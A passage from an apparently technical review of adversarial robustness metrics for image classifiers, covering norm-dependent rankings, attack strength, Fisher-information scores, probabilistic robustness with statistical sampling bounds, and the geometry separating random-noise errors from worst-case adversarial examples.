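| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
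| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Each network ranks first under the norm it was trained for and does much worse under at least one other norm. This isn't inevitable, since three of the ImageNet networks rank in the top four under all four norms.

### What the index still depends on

The index weights all radii equally instead of using just one. Because the area is a mean distance, an image with a distance of 40/255 adds ten times as much as one with a distance of 4/255. Q therefore ranks above P on the index, although an attacker limited to 4/255 could break two of Q's five images and none of P's. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show at which radii a network is robust, and advise users to consider which radii matter to them.

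Adding a network to the pool can change the other networks' scores but not their order, because all the scores have the same denominator, the frontier's mean distance. Suppose a third network joins P and Q, with a distance of 20 on the first image and 0 on the rest. It raises the frontier's mean distance from 8.2 to 11.2, so P's index falls from 71% to 52% and Q's from 83% to 61%.

C6's index of 87.7% under ℓ∞ means that its mean distance is 87.7% of what one would get by picking the best of these 20 networks for each image. The index depends on the pool, so if all 20 networks were fragile, the top one could still score close to 100%. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed pool so that new networks can be compared with the same frontier. This keeps the scores comparable but doesn't give them an absolute meaning. The mean distance has an absolute meaning and gives the same ranking.

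Mean distance was already in use in 2015, when *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* compared it with the average perturbation needed to turn a training image into one of the opposite class. This baseline depends on the data, not on which other networks are in the comparison.

The choice of attacks also affects the ranking. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares attacks on a given network by the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. All the attacks in Scionis and colleagues' pool use gradients, so they could greatly overestimate the distances for a network with masked gradients. Those distances would also raise the frontier and lower every other network's index.

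Changing the attack can eliminate one network's lead over another even at a fixed radius. At the standard ℓ2 radius, network C19 has a robust accuracy of 71.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.3% for network C5. Under the new attacks, C19 has 70.3% and C5 has 70.4%. The lower figure for each network is the tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy, and on that basis the two are tied at 70.3%.

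### Stronger attacks and unequal tests

Running the same attack for longer can have a much larger effect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features), each with a simple classifier on top. They kept the norm and radius fixed and increased projected gradient descent from 10 steps to 200. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under the attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 percentage points for DINO ViT-S/16.

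The survival rate after 10 steps gave no hint of which encoders would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later drop was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship. A better warning sign was how much further the 10-step attack reduced the correct label's lead than a single step did. Huang and colleagues divide this extra reduction by the reduction that the gradient at the original image predicts for one step:

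drift = (reduction after 10 steps − reduction after 1 step) / predicted reduction

High drift means that the attack gains a lot by changing direction, so further steps may strengthen it more. Drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later drop. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points. Testing the 11 encoders with the highest drift would have found 11 of these, while choosing encoders by survival rate would have found five. These networks had no special defences, so their drops may well be larger than those of adversarially trained networks.

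A ranking can also go wrong because each network faces a different attack. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 covered three single-step attacks, five radii and three random seeds. The attacks differ in how they scale the gradient g:

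- The fast gradient sign method changes every value by ε, using only the signs of g.
- The ℓ2 attack scales g to a Euclidean length of ε.
- The ℓ∞ attack scales g so that its largest entry is ε.

The fast gradient sign method and the ℓ∞ attack both stay within the same ℓ∞ ball, but the ℓ∞ attack is much weaker because it changes most values by less than ε. At ε = 8/255, its average perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of 0.16, compared with 0.67 for the sign method. The next table gives accuracy under attack at ε = 16/255, or at an ℓ2 radius of 1 for the ℓ2 attack.

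| Trained with | Sign method | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign method | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| ℓ2 attack | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |
| No attack | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |

If each defended network is tested only against the attack it was trained with, the ℓ∞-trained network scores highest, with 82.1% against 72.1% and 69.6% for the other two. But its test is easier, since even the undefended network gets 76.6% on it, and it ranks last of the three under every attack applied to them all. Testing every network against the same attack removes this problem, but the order of the other two still depends on the attack, because the networks trained with the sign method and the ℓ2 attack each rank first under their own attack.

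Ismalej and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved an image's representation, the activity in the network's last hidden layer, relative to the typical distance between images. Every attack moved representations at least as far in the undefended network as in any defended one. Among the defended networks, the ℓ∞-trained one had the largest average movement over the three attacks at each of the three largest radii. Accuracy and geometry largely agree when the networks face the same attacks, since both then rank the ℓ∞-trained network last of the three defended ones, although the researchers present the results as a conflict between the two. The evidence comes from tiny networks and single-step attacks, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a guide to how common it is.

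### Six metrics, three rankings

Some metrics avoid attacks altogether and measure how sensitive a network's output is to its input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, use the Fisher information matrix F(x), which describes how a small perturbation δ changes the probabilities that the network gives to the labels:

change in the probabilities ≈ ½ δᵀ F(x) δ

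The change here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix F(x), written ‖F(x)‖, gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues define two scores from it. R_norm is the average of ‖F(x)‖ over the test images, where lower is better, and R_spec is the average of 1/‖F(x)‖ over the same images, where higher is better.

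They compared these scores with two gradient-based estimates and with the success rates of two attacks: projected gradient descent at 8/255 and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small ℓ2 perturbation. All four CIFAR-10 networks had been adversarially trained with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Metric | Ranking, most robust first |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz estimate, CLEVER's gradient estimate, R_norm | VGG16, ViT-B/16, ResNet18, DenseNet121 |
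| Carlini–Wagner success rate, R_spec | VGG16, ResNet18, ViT-B/16, DenseNet121 |
| Projected gradient descent success rate | VGG16, ResNet18, DenseNet121, ViT-B/16 |

All six metrics put VGG16 first, although the theoretical bounds in the same paper suggest it should be less robust than ResNet18 or ViT-B/16. The last two places under projected gradient descent are uncertain, because the success rates are 94.81% and 96.97% and the experiments used only 500 images. Zhang, Li and colleagues set that ranking aside because the networks had been trained against a different attack, but an attack that a network hasn't been trained against is often a more informative test.

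R_norm and R_spec disagree about ResNet18 and ViT-B/16 because R_norm averages the eigenvalues, while R_spec averages the reciprocals of the same eigenvalues. Suppose one network has eigenvalues of 0.001 and 1.999 on two images, and another has 0.5 on both. R_norm is 1 for the first network and 0.5 for the second, so the second looks more robust. R_spec reverses the ranking, with about 500 for the first and 2 for the second, because the reciprocal of 0.001 dominates the average. VGG16's R_spec of 97,685.6, against 124.61 for ResNet18, probably reflects a few images with eigenvalues close to zero.

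An eigenvalue close to zero can mean that the decision boundary is far away or that the network is very confident. In the earlier example of gradient masking, multiplying all the scores by 20 raised the correct label's lead from 10 to 200. That would shrink ‖F(x)‖ by a factor of about 10⁸⁰ and raise R_spec enormously. It wouldn't change any predictions, so the robustness curve under every norm would stay the same.

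## Probabilistic metrics: how often does a random perturbation cause an error?

Probabilistic metrics depend only on the labels that a network gives to randomly perturbed inputs, so multiplying all the network's output scores by 20 leaves the metrics unchanged. They require no gradients or attacks, but they require a perturbation distribution, and some also require a tolerance and a confidence level. Each of these choices can change a metric's value, and sometimes the ranking of networks.

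### Formal definitions

Webb and colleagues build their measure from a network, a perturbation distribution and a function s that is zero or positive whenever the network errs. For a classifier, s is the margin, the highest wrong score minus the right one. If φ(x′) is the probability density of the perturbed copy x′, the failure share is

p(x) = ∫ 1[s(x′) ≥ 0] φ(x′) dx′

The bracket equals 1 where the network errs and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the probability of an error. With a different s, the formula gives the probability of other failures, such as a wrong steering decision by an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

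Three metrics follow, where the average E and the probability Pr run over random labelled inputs (x, y):

- noisy accuracy = E[1 − p(x)]
- conditional noisy accuracy = E[1 − p(x), given h(x) = y]
- threshold robustness at tolerance κ = Pr[p(x) ≤ κ]

Robey and colleagues measured noisy accuracy and threshold robustness on CIFAR-10 using 100 perturbations per image, drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The table gives their results for two networks. It also gives an upper limit on conditional noisy accuracy, calculated by dividing noisy accuracy by clean accuracy.

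| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.38% | 84.38% |
| Noisy accuracy | 91.31% | 84.15% |
| Conditional noisy accuracy, at most | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Threshold robustness, κ = 0.1 | 86.35% | 83.18% |
| Threshold robustness, κ = 0.05 | 84.20% | 82.90% |
| Threshold robustness, κ = 0.01 | 79.17% | 82.32% |

The ordinary network's noisy accuracy is seven points higher, but its conditional noisy accuracy is almost certainly lower. A network reaches the upper limit on conditional noisy accuracy if noise never corrects an image that it already misclassifies. For the adversarially trained network to fall below 96.7%, noise would have to correct about one in six noisy copies of its misclassified images, which is unlikely for a network whose accuracy barely changes under noise. The two metrics can rank networks differently because noisy accuracy also depends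 on how many images a network classifies correctly without noise, while conditional noisy accuracy measures only how often those correct answers survive noise.

### Choosing the distribution and the tolerance

Changing the perturbation distribution can change the failure share by many orders of magnitude, even if every perturbation stays within the ball. For example, a linear classifier might have two labels and 3,072 input values, where raising any value by 1 raises or lowers the correct label's lead by exactly 1. At some image, that lead might be 100 times the ball's radius, ε. Random changes to the values mostly cancel out, and their combined effect on the lead follows a bell curve centred on zero. The failure share is the probability that this effect eliminates the lead.

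| Perturbation distribution | Standard deviation of the effect | Failure share |
|---|---|---|
| Each value moves by exactly ε, up or down at random | 55ε | 0.036 |
| Uniform over the ball | 32ε | 0.0009 |
| Uniform over a ball of half the radius | 16ε | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With a tolerance of 0.01, this image fails under the first distribution and passes easily under the other two. The uniform distribution is the conventional choice, but nothing about the ball makes it the right one. Webb and colleagues note that the distribution could also give more weight to more damaging errors.

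Random perturbations can also transform the whole image. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) gives the example of a car's camera that shakes on a bumpy road and takes rotated or blurred pictures. A rotation that a person would hardly notice can move an image far outside any small ℓ∞ ball around the original. The method randomly draws the parameters of the transformation, such as the angle, and counts errors in the same way. The score then depends on the range of angles and how likely each one is, which the tester may not know.

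The tolerance κ can reverse a ranking. In Robey and colleagues' results, the ordinary network scores 1.3 points higher than the adversarially trained network at κ = 0.05 but 3.2 points lower at κ = 0.01. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the ordinary network's score by 7.2 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 0.9. This change affects only images whose failure shares lie between the two tolerances, so most of the adversarially trained network's images have failure shares below 0.01 or above 0.1.

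Mu and Lim object that κ is an extra parameter that needs its own justification, and that a generous value inflates the score. Sometimes the application provides that justification. Zhang and colleagues compare the tolerance to the occasional message loss that users of a wireless network accept. But a tolerance that sounds strict may still allow frequent errors. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and each frame has fresh noise, a failure share of 0.01 means a wrong label about every three seconds on average.

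Another approach is to fix the tolerance and vary the radius. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call the failure share "adversarial density". They define an image's "adversarial hardness" as the largest radius at which a statistical test still finds the density within the tolerance. Hardness is the probabilistic counterpart of the minimum adversarial distance. In their experiments it correlated strongly with the distances that attacks found, although they caution that the two quantities are different.

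### Adding a confidence level

Threshold robustness depends on whether p(x) exceeds κ, but for a large network testers can usually only estimate p(x) from a sample. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a confidence level 1 − α, and call a network probabilistically robust at x if

Pr[ p(x) < κ ] ≥ 1 − α

Mu and Lim complain that a score based on this definition is a probability of a probability of a probability. Each layer is simple once it is clear what varies:

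- Perturbations vary: p(x) is the share of random copies of one image that the network gets wrong.
- Samples vary: if p(x) is really above κ, a lucky sample lets the image pass with probability at most α.
- Images vary: the score is the share of test images that pass.

The formula hides the middle layer. For a given network and image, p(x) is a fixed number, so "the probability that p(x) is below κ" is either 0 or 1. Only the sample is random, and the guarantee has to be about the result of the test:

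Pr[ the image passes ] ≤ α whenever p(x) > κ

This also means that α is not the share of passes that are wrong, though Mu and Lim loosely describe it as the failure rate of the conclusion. Suppose α is 5%, there are 10,000 test images, and every image within the tolerance passes. If 9,000 images are within the tolerance, then on average at most 50 of the other 1,000 pass by mistake, which is under 1% of all passes. If only 100 are within the tolerance, an average of up to 495 of the rest may pass by mistake, which would be more than 80% of all passes.

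Raising the confidence level lowers the score. The next table assumes 1,000 draws per image and a tolerance of 0.01. The last column is for an image that should pass, because its failure share of 0.005 is half the tolerance.

| Confidence level | Errors allowed in 1,000 draws | Chance that the image passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 62% |
| 95% | 4 | 44% |
| 99% | 2 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 4% |

With 10,000 draws, the same image would almost always pass at any of these levels. A score with a confidence level therefore depends partly on how many draws the tester takes, much as certified accuracy depends on the verifier's time limit.

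### What a finite sample can establish

Suppose the network gets all n random copies of an image right. If its failure share were κ, the chance of this would be (1 − κ)ⁿ, and if its failure share were higher, the chance would be lower still. To rule out failure shares above κ with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − κ)

| Tolerance κ | Error-free draws needed |
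|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million |

Each image needs approximately 3/κ draws, where κ is the tolerance. For 10,000 test images, a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 3 million draws in total, and a tolerance of one in a million takes 30 billion. No number of draws can establish that p(x) = 0, although a single error proves that p(x) is greater than 0.

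Robey and colleagues draw 100 perturbations per image, which is too few to judge reliably whether any one image is robust at κ = 0.01. They count an image as robust if the network classifies at least 99 of the 100 perturbed copies correctly. An image with a failure share of 0.02, twice the tolerance, passes this test 40% of the time, and one with a failure share of 0.005 fails it 9% of the time. These two kinds of mistake partly cancel over a test set, so the average may still be about right.

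Noisy accuracy takes much less computation to estimate because it doesn't require deciding whether each image is robust. One randomly perturbed copy of each test image gives an unbiased estimate. For a network with 91% noisy accuracy and 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points.

The number of draws needed also depends on how close an image's true failure share is to the tolerance κ. By a standard formula that Mu and Lim quote, a test with κ = 0.01 and a 5% risk of error in each direction needs about 3,100 draws if the true share is 0.005, and about 100,000 if it is 0.009. Baluta and colleagues avoid having to decide borderline cases by allowing a margin of error η. With high probability, their program PROVERO must return "yes" if p(x) is at most κ and "no" if p(x) is above κ + η. Either answer is acceptable if p(x) falls between those limits.

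Cruder formulas need many more draws. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded quantity, guarantees with confidence 1 − α that an estimate from n draws is within

√( ln(2/α) / 2n )

of the truth. By this formula, ruling out a failure share above 0.01 takes about 18,400 error-free draws instead of 299, because the inequality takes no advantage of the small variance that goes with rare errors. Baluta and colleagues calculate that a direct estimate with κ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and 99% confidence would take over 55 million draws for a single image, or more than 1,083 hours of computing on a large network. Yet 44 error-free draws are enough to rule out a failure share above 0.1 with the same confidence. PROVERO exploits this gap by varying the thresholds it tests, so that clear cases finish early.

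### Stopping when the result looks good

All these calculations assume that the tester fixes n in advance. If the tester instead kept drawing until 299 copies in a row were error-free, the run would prove nothing, because any image with a failure share below 1 would eventually produce such a run. An image with a failure share of 0.02 would take about 21,000 draws on average.

Zhang and colleagues address this with an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at every sample size at once. The tester can therefore look at the results at any time and stop when they are precise enough. The adaptive inequality gives a wider interval, with a margin of about ±2.4 percentage points at 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, compared with ±1.4 for the ordinary inequality.

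Their method also counts a success only if the perturbation moves every output probability by less than half the gap between the top two labels. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for the label to stay the same. If the top two probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the method counts a failure, even though the label is the same and its probability has risen. The estimated failure rate is therefore an upper bound on how often the label changes. Unlike the metrics defined above, it can also change when someone rescales the network's scores.

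### Two errors in thirty draws

The exact binomial test handles samples that contain some errors. To show that p(x) ≤ κ, one assumes the opposite and calculates how likely a sample with k errors or fewer would be if the failure share were exactly κ:

p-value = Σ C(n, i) κⁱ (1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. The image passes if the p-value is at most α. When k = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − κ)ⁿ, which gives the table of error-free draws above.

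The Agresti–Coull interval is an approximation that avoids the sum. It adds a few imaginary draws to the sample, half of them errors, and puts a bell-curve interval around the result. With z = 1.645 for 5% in one tail:

p̃ = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

limits = p̃ ± z √( p̃(1 − p̃) / (n + z²) )

Mu and Lim compare the two methods on a sample of 30 draws with 2 errors and a tolerance of 0.01. The exact p-value is

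0.7397 + 0.2242 + 0.0328 = 0.9967

which is nowhere near 0.05, so the image doesn't pass. For the approximation, p̃ is 0.1025 and the lower limit is 0.0153. Mu and Lim's arithmetic is right in both cases. But they then state that a lower limit above κ is grounds for concluding that the failure share is at most κ, and that the approximation therefore passes an image that the exact test does not. They present this as a sign that the approximation is unsafe.

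The rule is backwards, because a lower limit of 0.0153 means the failure share is probably above 1.5%, which is evidence against robustness. To show robustness, the upper limit must be below κ, and here it is 0.19. Neither method shows that the image is robust, which is expected when 6.7% of the draws were errors.

The methods also agree in the other direction. If the failure share were 0.01, the chance of two or more errors in 30 draws would be 0.036, so the exact test also gives evidence at the 5% level that the failure share is above the tolerance. No sample of 30 could have shown robustness at κ = 0.01, because even with no errors the p-value would be 0.74.

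The exact test is still a sensible choice because it guarantees the stated error rate at any sample size. But the example gives no reason to think that the approximation overstates robustness. When no errors occur, the approximation is stricter, since its upper limit falls below 0.01 only after 324 draws, compared with 299 for the exact test.

### Multi-level splitting for rare failures

Plain sampling breaks down when failures are very rare. Webb and colleagues adapted a method called multi-level splitting, which replaces one very unlikely event with a chain of moderately unlikely ones. With the settings from their main experiment, it works like this:

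1. Draw 10,000 random copies of the image and compute the margin of each. Nearly all the margins are negative, because the network gets the copies right.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the margins reach.
3. Delete the other 90% of the copies, and duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that leaves the ball or takes the margin below the level. This spreads the duplicates over the part of the ball above the level.
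5. Set a higher level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches zero, where errors begin.
6. Multiply the shares of copies that reached each level.

If 10% of the copies pass at each of five levels and 30% of those left are errors, the share of failures is about 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

Each round takes up to 10 million evaluations of the network, but the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as errors become rarer. If a share of 10⁻¹² of perturbations causes an error, the method needs about 12 rounds, or up to about 120 million evaluations. Plain sampling would need a trillion draws to find one error on average.

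If the ball contains no errors, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen floor (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment) and report a failure share of zero.

They tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that some input violates 172 of them. Splitting gave the right answer for all 500, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes each with 10 billion draws, but found no violation for eight of the 172. On an image network with about 2 million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare, and took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate instead of about an hour.

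The errors that splitting finds are real, so the share of correctly classified images for which it finds none is another upper bound on robust accuracy. However, a splitting estimate of zero is weaker evidence than 3 million error-free draws because it has no confidence level. The copies move towards higher margins, so they could miss a small pocket of errors surrounded by points where the network is confidently right. Using too few random steps also biases the estimate, and the CIFAR-10 images needed more steps than handwritten digits. Webb and colleagues accept that when there is a capable attacker, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are.

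Other estimators start by locating the region where the rare errors occur. Mangal and colleagues proposed enclosing every possible violation in simple shapes, sampling only inside them, and weighting the results by the probability that an input falls inside each shape. Zhao lists later methods that use gradients to guide the random steps or replace sampling with mathematical bounds on the network's output.

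### Guarantees beyond single inputs

Testing one image doesn't guarantee anything about another, so the algorithm in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends splitting to a distribution of inputs produced by a generator. It perturbs each generated input at random, records the average and spread of the margins, and runs splitting on only some of the inputs. A linear model fitted to those inputs then uses the margins to predict, for every input, the share of perturbations that cause an error. This saves a lot of computation, but the accuracy of the predictions depends on the linear model, and the result applies to real inputs only if the generated ones resemble them.

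Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, take a different approach, which is deterministic inside the ball and probabilistic across inputs. For each random input, they record the network's confidence in its answer and the distance d(x) to the nearest point where the answer changes, as measured by an attack or a verifier. Their guarantee concerns new inputs on which the network is at least as confident as some level c:

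Pr[ d(x) < r, given confidence ≥ c ] < γ/q

Here r is a distance, q is a minimum share of inputs on which the network is that confident, and γ is the probability mass that a sample can miss.

We can plot each sampled input as a point, with distance on one axis and confidence on the other. The counterexamples to a given claim are the points with a distance below r and a confidence of at least c, which lie in one corner of the plot. A sample is a γ-net if it has at least one point in every such corner with a probability of γ or more. So if a γ-net has no points in a corner, that corner's probability must be below γ. Dividing this bound by q gives a bound for confident inputs only.

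Corners are such simple shapes that a large enough random sample is very likely to be a γ-net, whatever the network, the number of classes or the size of the images. With γ = 0.0001, q = 0.01 and 99% confidence overall, Blohm and colleagues need 989,534 inputs to guarantee that fewer than 1% of confident inputs violate the claim. A looser version with a 5% limit needs 31,635. Most of the 989,534 inputs are needed to cover every combination of r and c at once. For a single corner chosen in advance, the formula for error-free draws gives about 53,000.

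The lower bound for any new input is then the smallest distance among sampled inputs with at least the same confidence. As with Zhao's definition, the bound doesn't depend on the true label, so it can be large even when the network is confidently wrong.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how one measures the distances. A verifier gives true lower bounds, but Blohm and colleagues could run one only on networks for handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 they used projected gradient descent, which can overestimate the distance. The CIFAR-10 guarantee therefore limits only how often the same attack would succeed at a short distance on new inputs, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

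Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks and checked each guarantee against 10,000 test images. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials. The other 19 are more than the two or three exceptions expected at 99% confidence, although repeated trials on the same networks are not independent. Most of the exceptions were small, and Blohm and colleagues trace many of them to particular splits of the data. In the worst case for the largest network, the guarantee failed for 1.7% of the test images that the network classified confidently, when it should have failed for less than 1%.

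The likely cause is the sample itself. The theorem requires fresh random inputs from the real data distribution, and no dataset had a million to spare, so Blohm and colleagues added random noise to a much smaller set of images. They prove a version of the theorem for such substitutes. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the two distributions, the limit becomes

(γ + Λ) / (q − Λ)

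For the CIFAR-10 settings, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes it uninformative. Noisy copies of 10,000 photographs could easily differ from new photographs by more than 0.005, so the 211 consistent trials are better evidence for the method on these datasets than the theorem is.

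## Why a network can pass almost every random test and fail every worst-case test

For a linear classifier, simple formulas give the effect of both the worst perturbation and a typical random one, so we can use them to show how small an image's failure share can be when an adversarial example exists.

### The gap for a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier has two labels and d input values. At some image, the correct label's score leads the other label's by m, and raising input value i by 1 changes that lead by the weight wᵢ. A perturbation δ changes the lead from m to m + w·δ, and the classifier errs once the lead is negative.

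In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the worst perturbation moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the lead. The total effect is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values:

worst-case shift = ε‖w‖₁

A uniform draw moves each value by a random amount between −ε and ε, with mean 0 and variance ε²/3. The changes are independent, so their variances add up:

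standard deviation of the random shift = ε‖w‖₂ / √3

Now write the lead as a fraction c of the worst-case shift, so that m = cε‖w‖₁. An adversarial example exists whenever c is below 1. A random draw causes an error only if it lowers the lead by more than z standard deviations, where

z = c√3 · ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

If all the weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so z = c√(3 × 3,072) = 96c.

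| Lead as a fraction of the worst-case shift | z | Failure share (normal approximation) | Upper bound, exp(−z²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The third column uses a normal distribution for the sum of 3,072 random changes, which is only approximately correct so far from the centre. The last column is a rigorous bound for any weights and any d. For a uniform change δᵢ, the average of exp(tδᵢ) is at most exp(t²ε²/6), which is the average for a normal variable with the same variance. The usual tail bound for normal variables therefore applies here too.

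Suppose the classifier gets every test image right with c = 0.05. Its robust accuracy is 0%. Because the classifier is linear, one step of the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation, which makes it misclassify every image. Its noisy accuracy is 99.99992%. Testing 10,000 images with 100 draws each, as Robey and colleagues did, would produce fewer than one error on average. With c = 0.1, the first error would take about 80,000 years to find at a billion draws per second.

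Random perturbations differ from the worst one more in direction than in size. A uniform draw has an ℓ2 length of about 32ε, compared with 55ε for the worst perturbation. The effects of a random draw's changes on the lead nearly cancel out, while all 3,072 changes in the worst perturbation lower it.

### How many input values matter

The 96 in the formula comes from weighting all 3,072 values equally. If the classifier puts equal weight on only k values and none on the rest, z is c√(3k). The next table keeps c at 0.05, so an adversarial example exists in every row.

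| Input values that matter | Example | Failure share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a single pixel value | 0.475 |
| 100 | a small patch | 0.19 |
| 784 | a whole handwritten digit | 0.008 |
| 3,072 | a whole CIFAR-10 image | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 150,528 | a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | about 10⁻²⁴⁷ |

With a single input value, the gap is small because a random change goes the wrong way half the time. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares the radius at which uniform ℓ∞ noise starts to cause a given share of errors with the radius at which the first adversarial example appears. It proves that, for a linear classifier, the ratio of the first radius to the second is of the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which lies between 1 and √d. Weights that point in a random direction give about 0.8√d, so the gap doesn't require perfectly equal weights. At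 c = 0.05, such weights give a failure share of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ on a CIFAR-10 image.

The gap between random and worst-case tests also closes when the lead is very small. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* constructs a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, while the probability of a random error stays above a fixed constant. In the CIFAR-10 example this corresponds to c = 1/96, where z is 1 and 16% of random draws cause an error. Random testing would find those errors quickly. It misses errors around images whose lead is large enough to withstand noise but still far below the worst-case shift.

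### Curved boundaries

A neural network's decision boundary isn't flat, and in principle its curvature could remove the gap between random and worst-case robustness. If the network were right inside a ball centred on the image and wrong everywhere outside it, the boundary would be equally far away in every direction, so a random perturbation would cause an error at the same size as a worst-case one.

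*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives how curved a decision boundary can be while the gap between random and worst-case robustness persists. It measures how far one must move along a random line, in either direction, before the label changes. For a flat boundary, this distance is of the order of √d times the shortest ℓ2 distance to the boundary, where d is the input dimension. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* had already proved a similar result for linear classifiers, with an explicit constant. For a CIFAR-10 image, that earlier result implies that random noise must be at least 17 times as long as the adversarial perturbation to cause errors in 1% of draws.

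Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to curved boundaries. They define curvature as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where the fit is tightest. The √d rule still holds, up to constants, if the curvature is small enough. For purely random noise on a CIFAR-10 image, their condition requires a ball with a radius more than 15,000 times the image's distance to the boundary. The evidence that networks meet this strict requirement is indirect, because measuring the curvature everywhere in so many dimensions is impractical.

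Some of that support comes from tests that mix random and worst-case noise. An attacker searches a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space for the smallest harmful perturbation. The theory predicts that its length will be √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four networks, with 1,000 images each and subspaces down to 1% of the dimensions. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the unrestricted minimum, which may still be hard to see on a large photograph.

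Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear classifier for handwritten digits, then used it to predict how much uniform random noise would make VGG-19, a deep network for photographs, misclassify an image on 1.5% of noise draws. The prediction was close on 200 images under every norm they tried. They also treated rounding as uniform noise and correctly predicted that most photographs would keep their label when coded with as few as 3 bits.

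### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The same geometry works in reverse. If a network makes visible errors under strong noise, a flat boundary implies that the nearest error is close. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use Gaussian noise, which adds a normal random number with standard deviation σ to every input value. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors and the boundary is flat, the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error is

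distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ is 0.1 and 1% of noisy copies are errors. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is, even though only 1% of noisy copies are errors.

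To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image reached a 1% error rate, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. For ordinary and noise-trained networks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, most results were close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples can be explained without an oddly shaped boundary, because they occur at about the distance that the error rate in noise suggests.

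This lets testers estimate adversarial distance with little computation and without an attack. They can increase the noise level σ until the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, then multiply that σ by 2.33. But the estimate extrapolates from distant errors to near ones, and it can be wrong in several ways.

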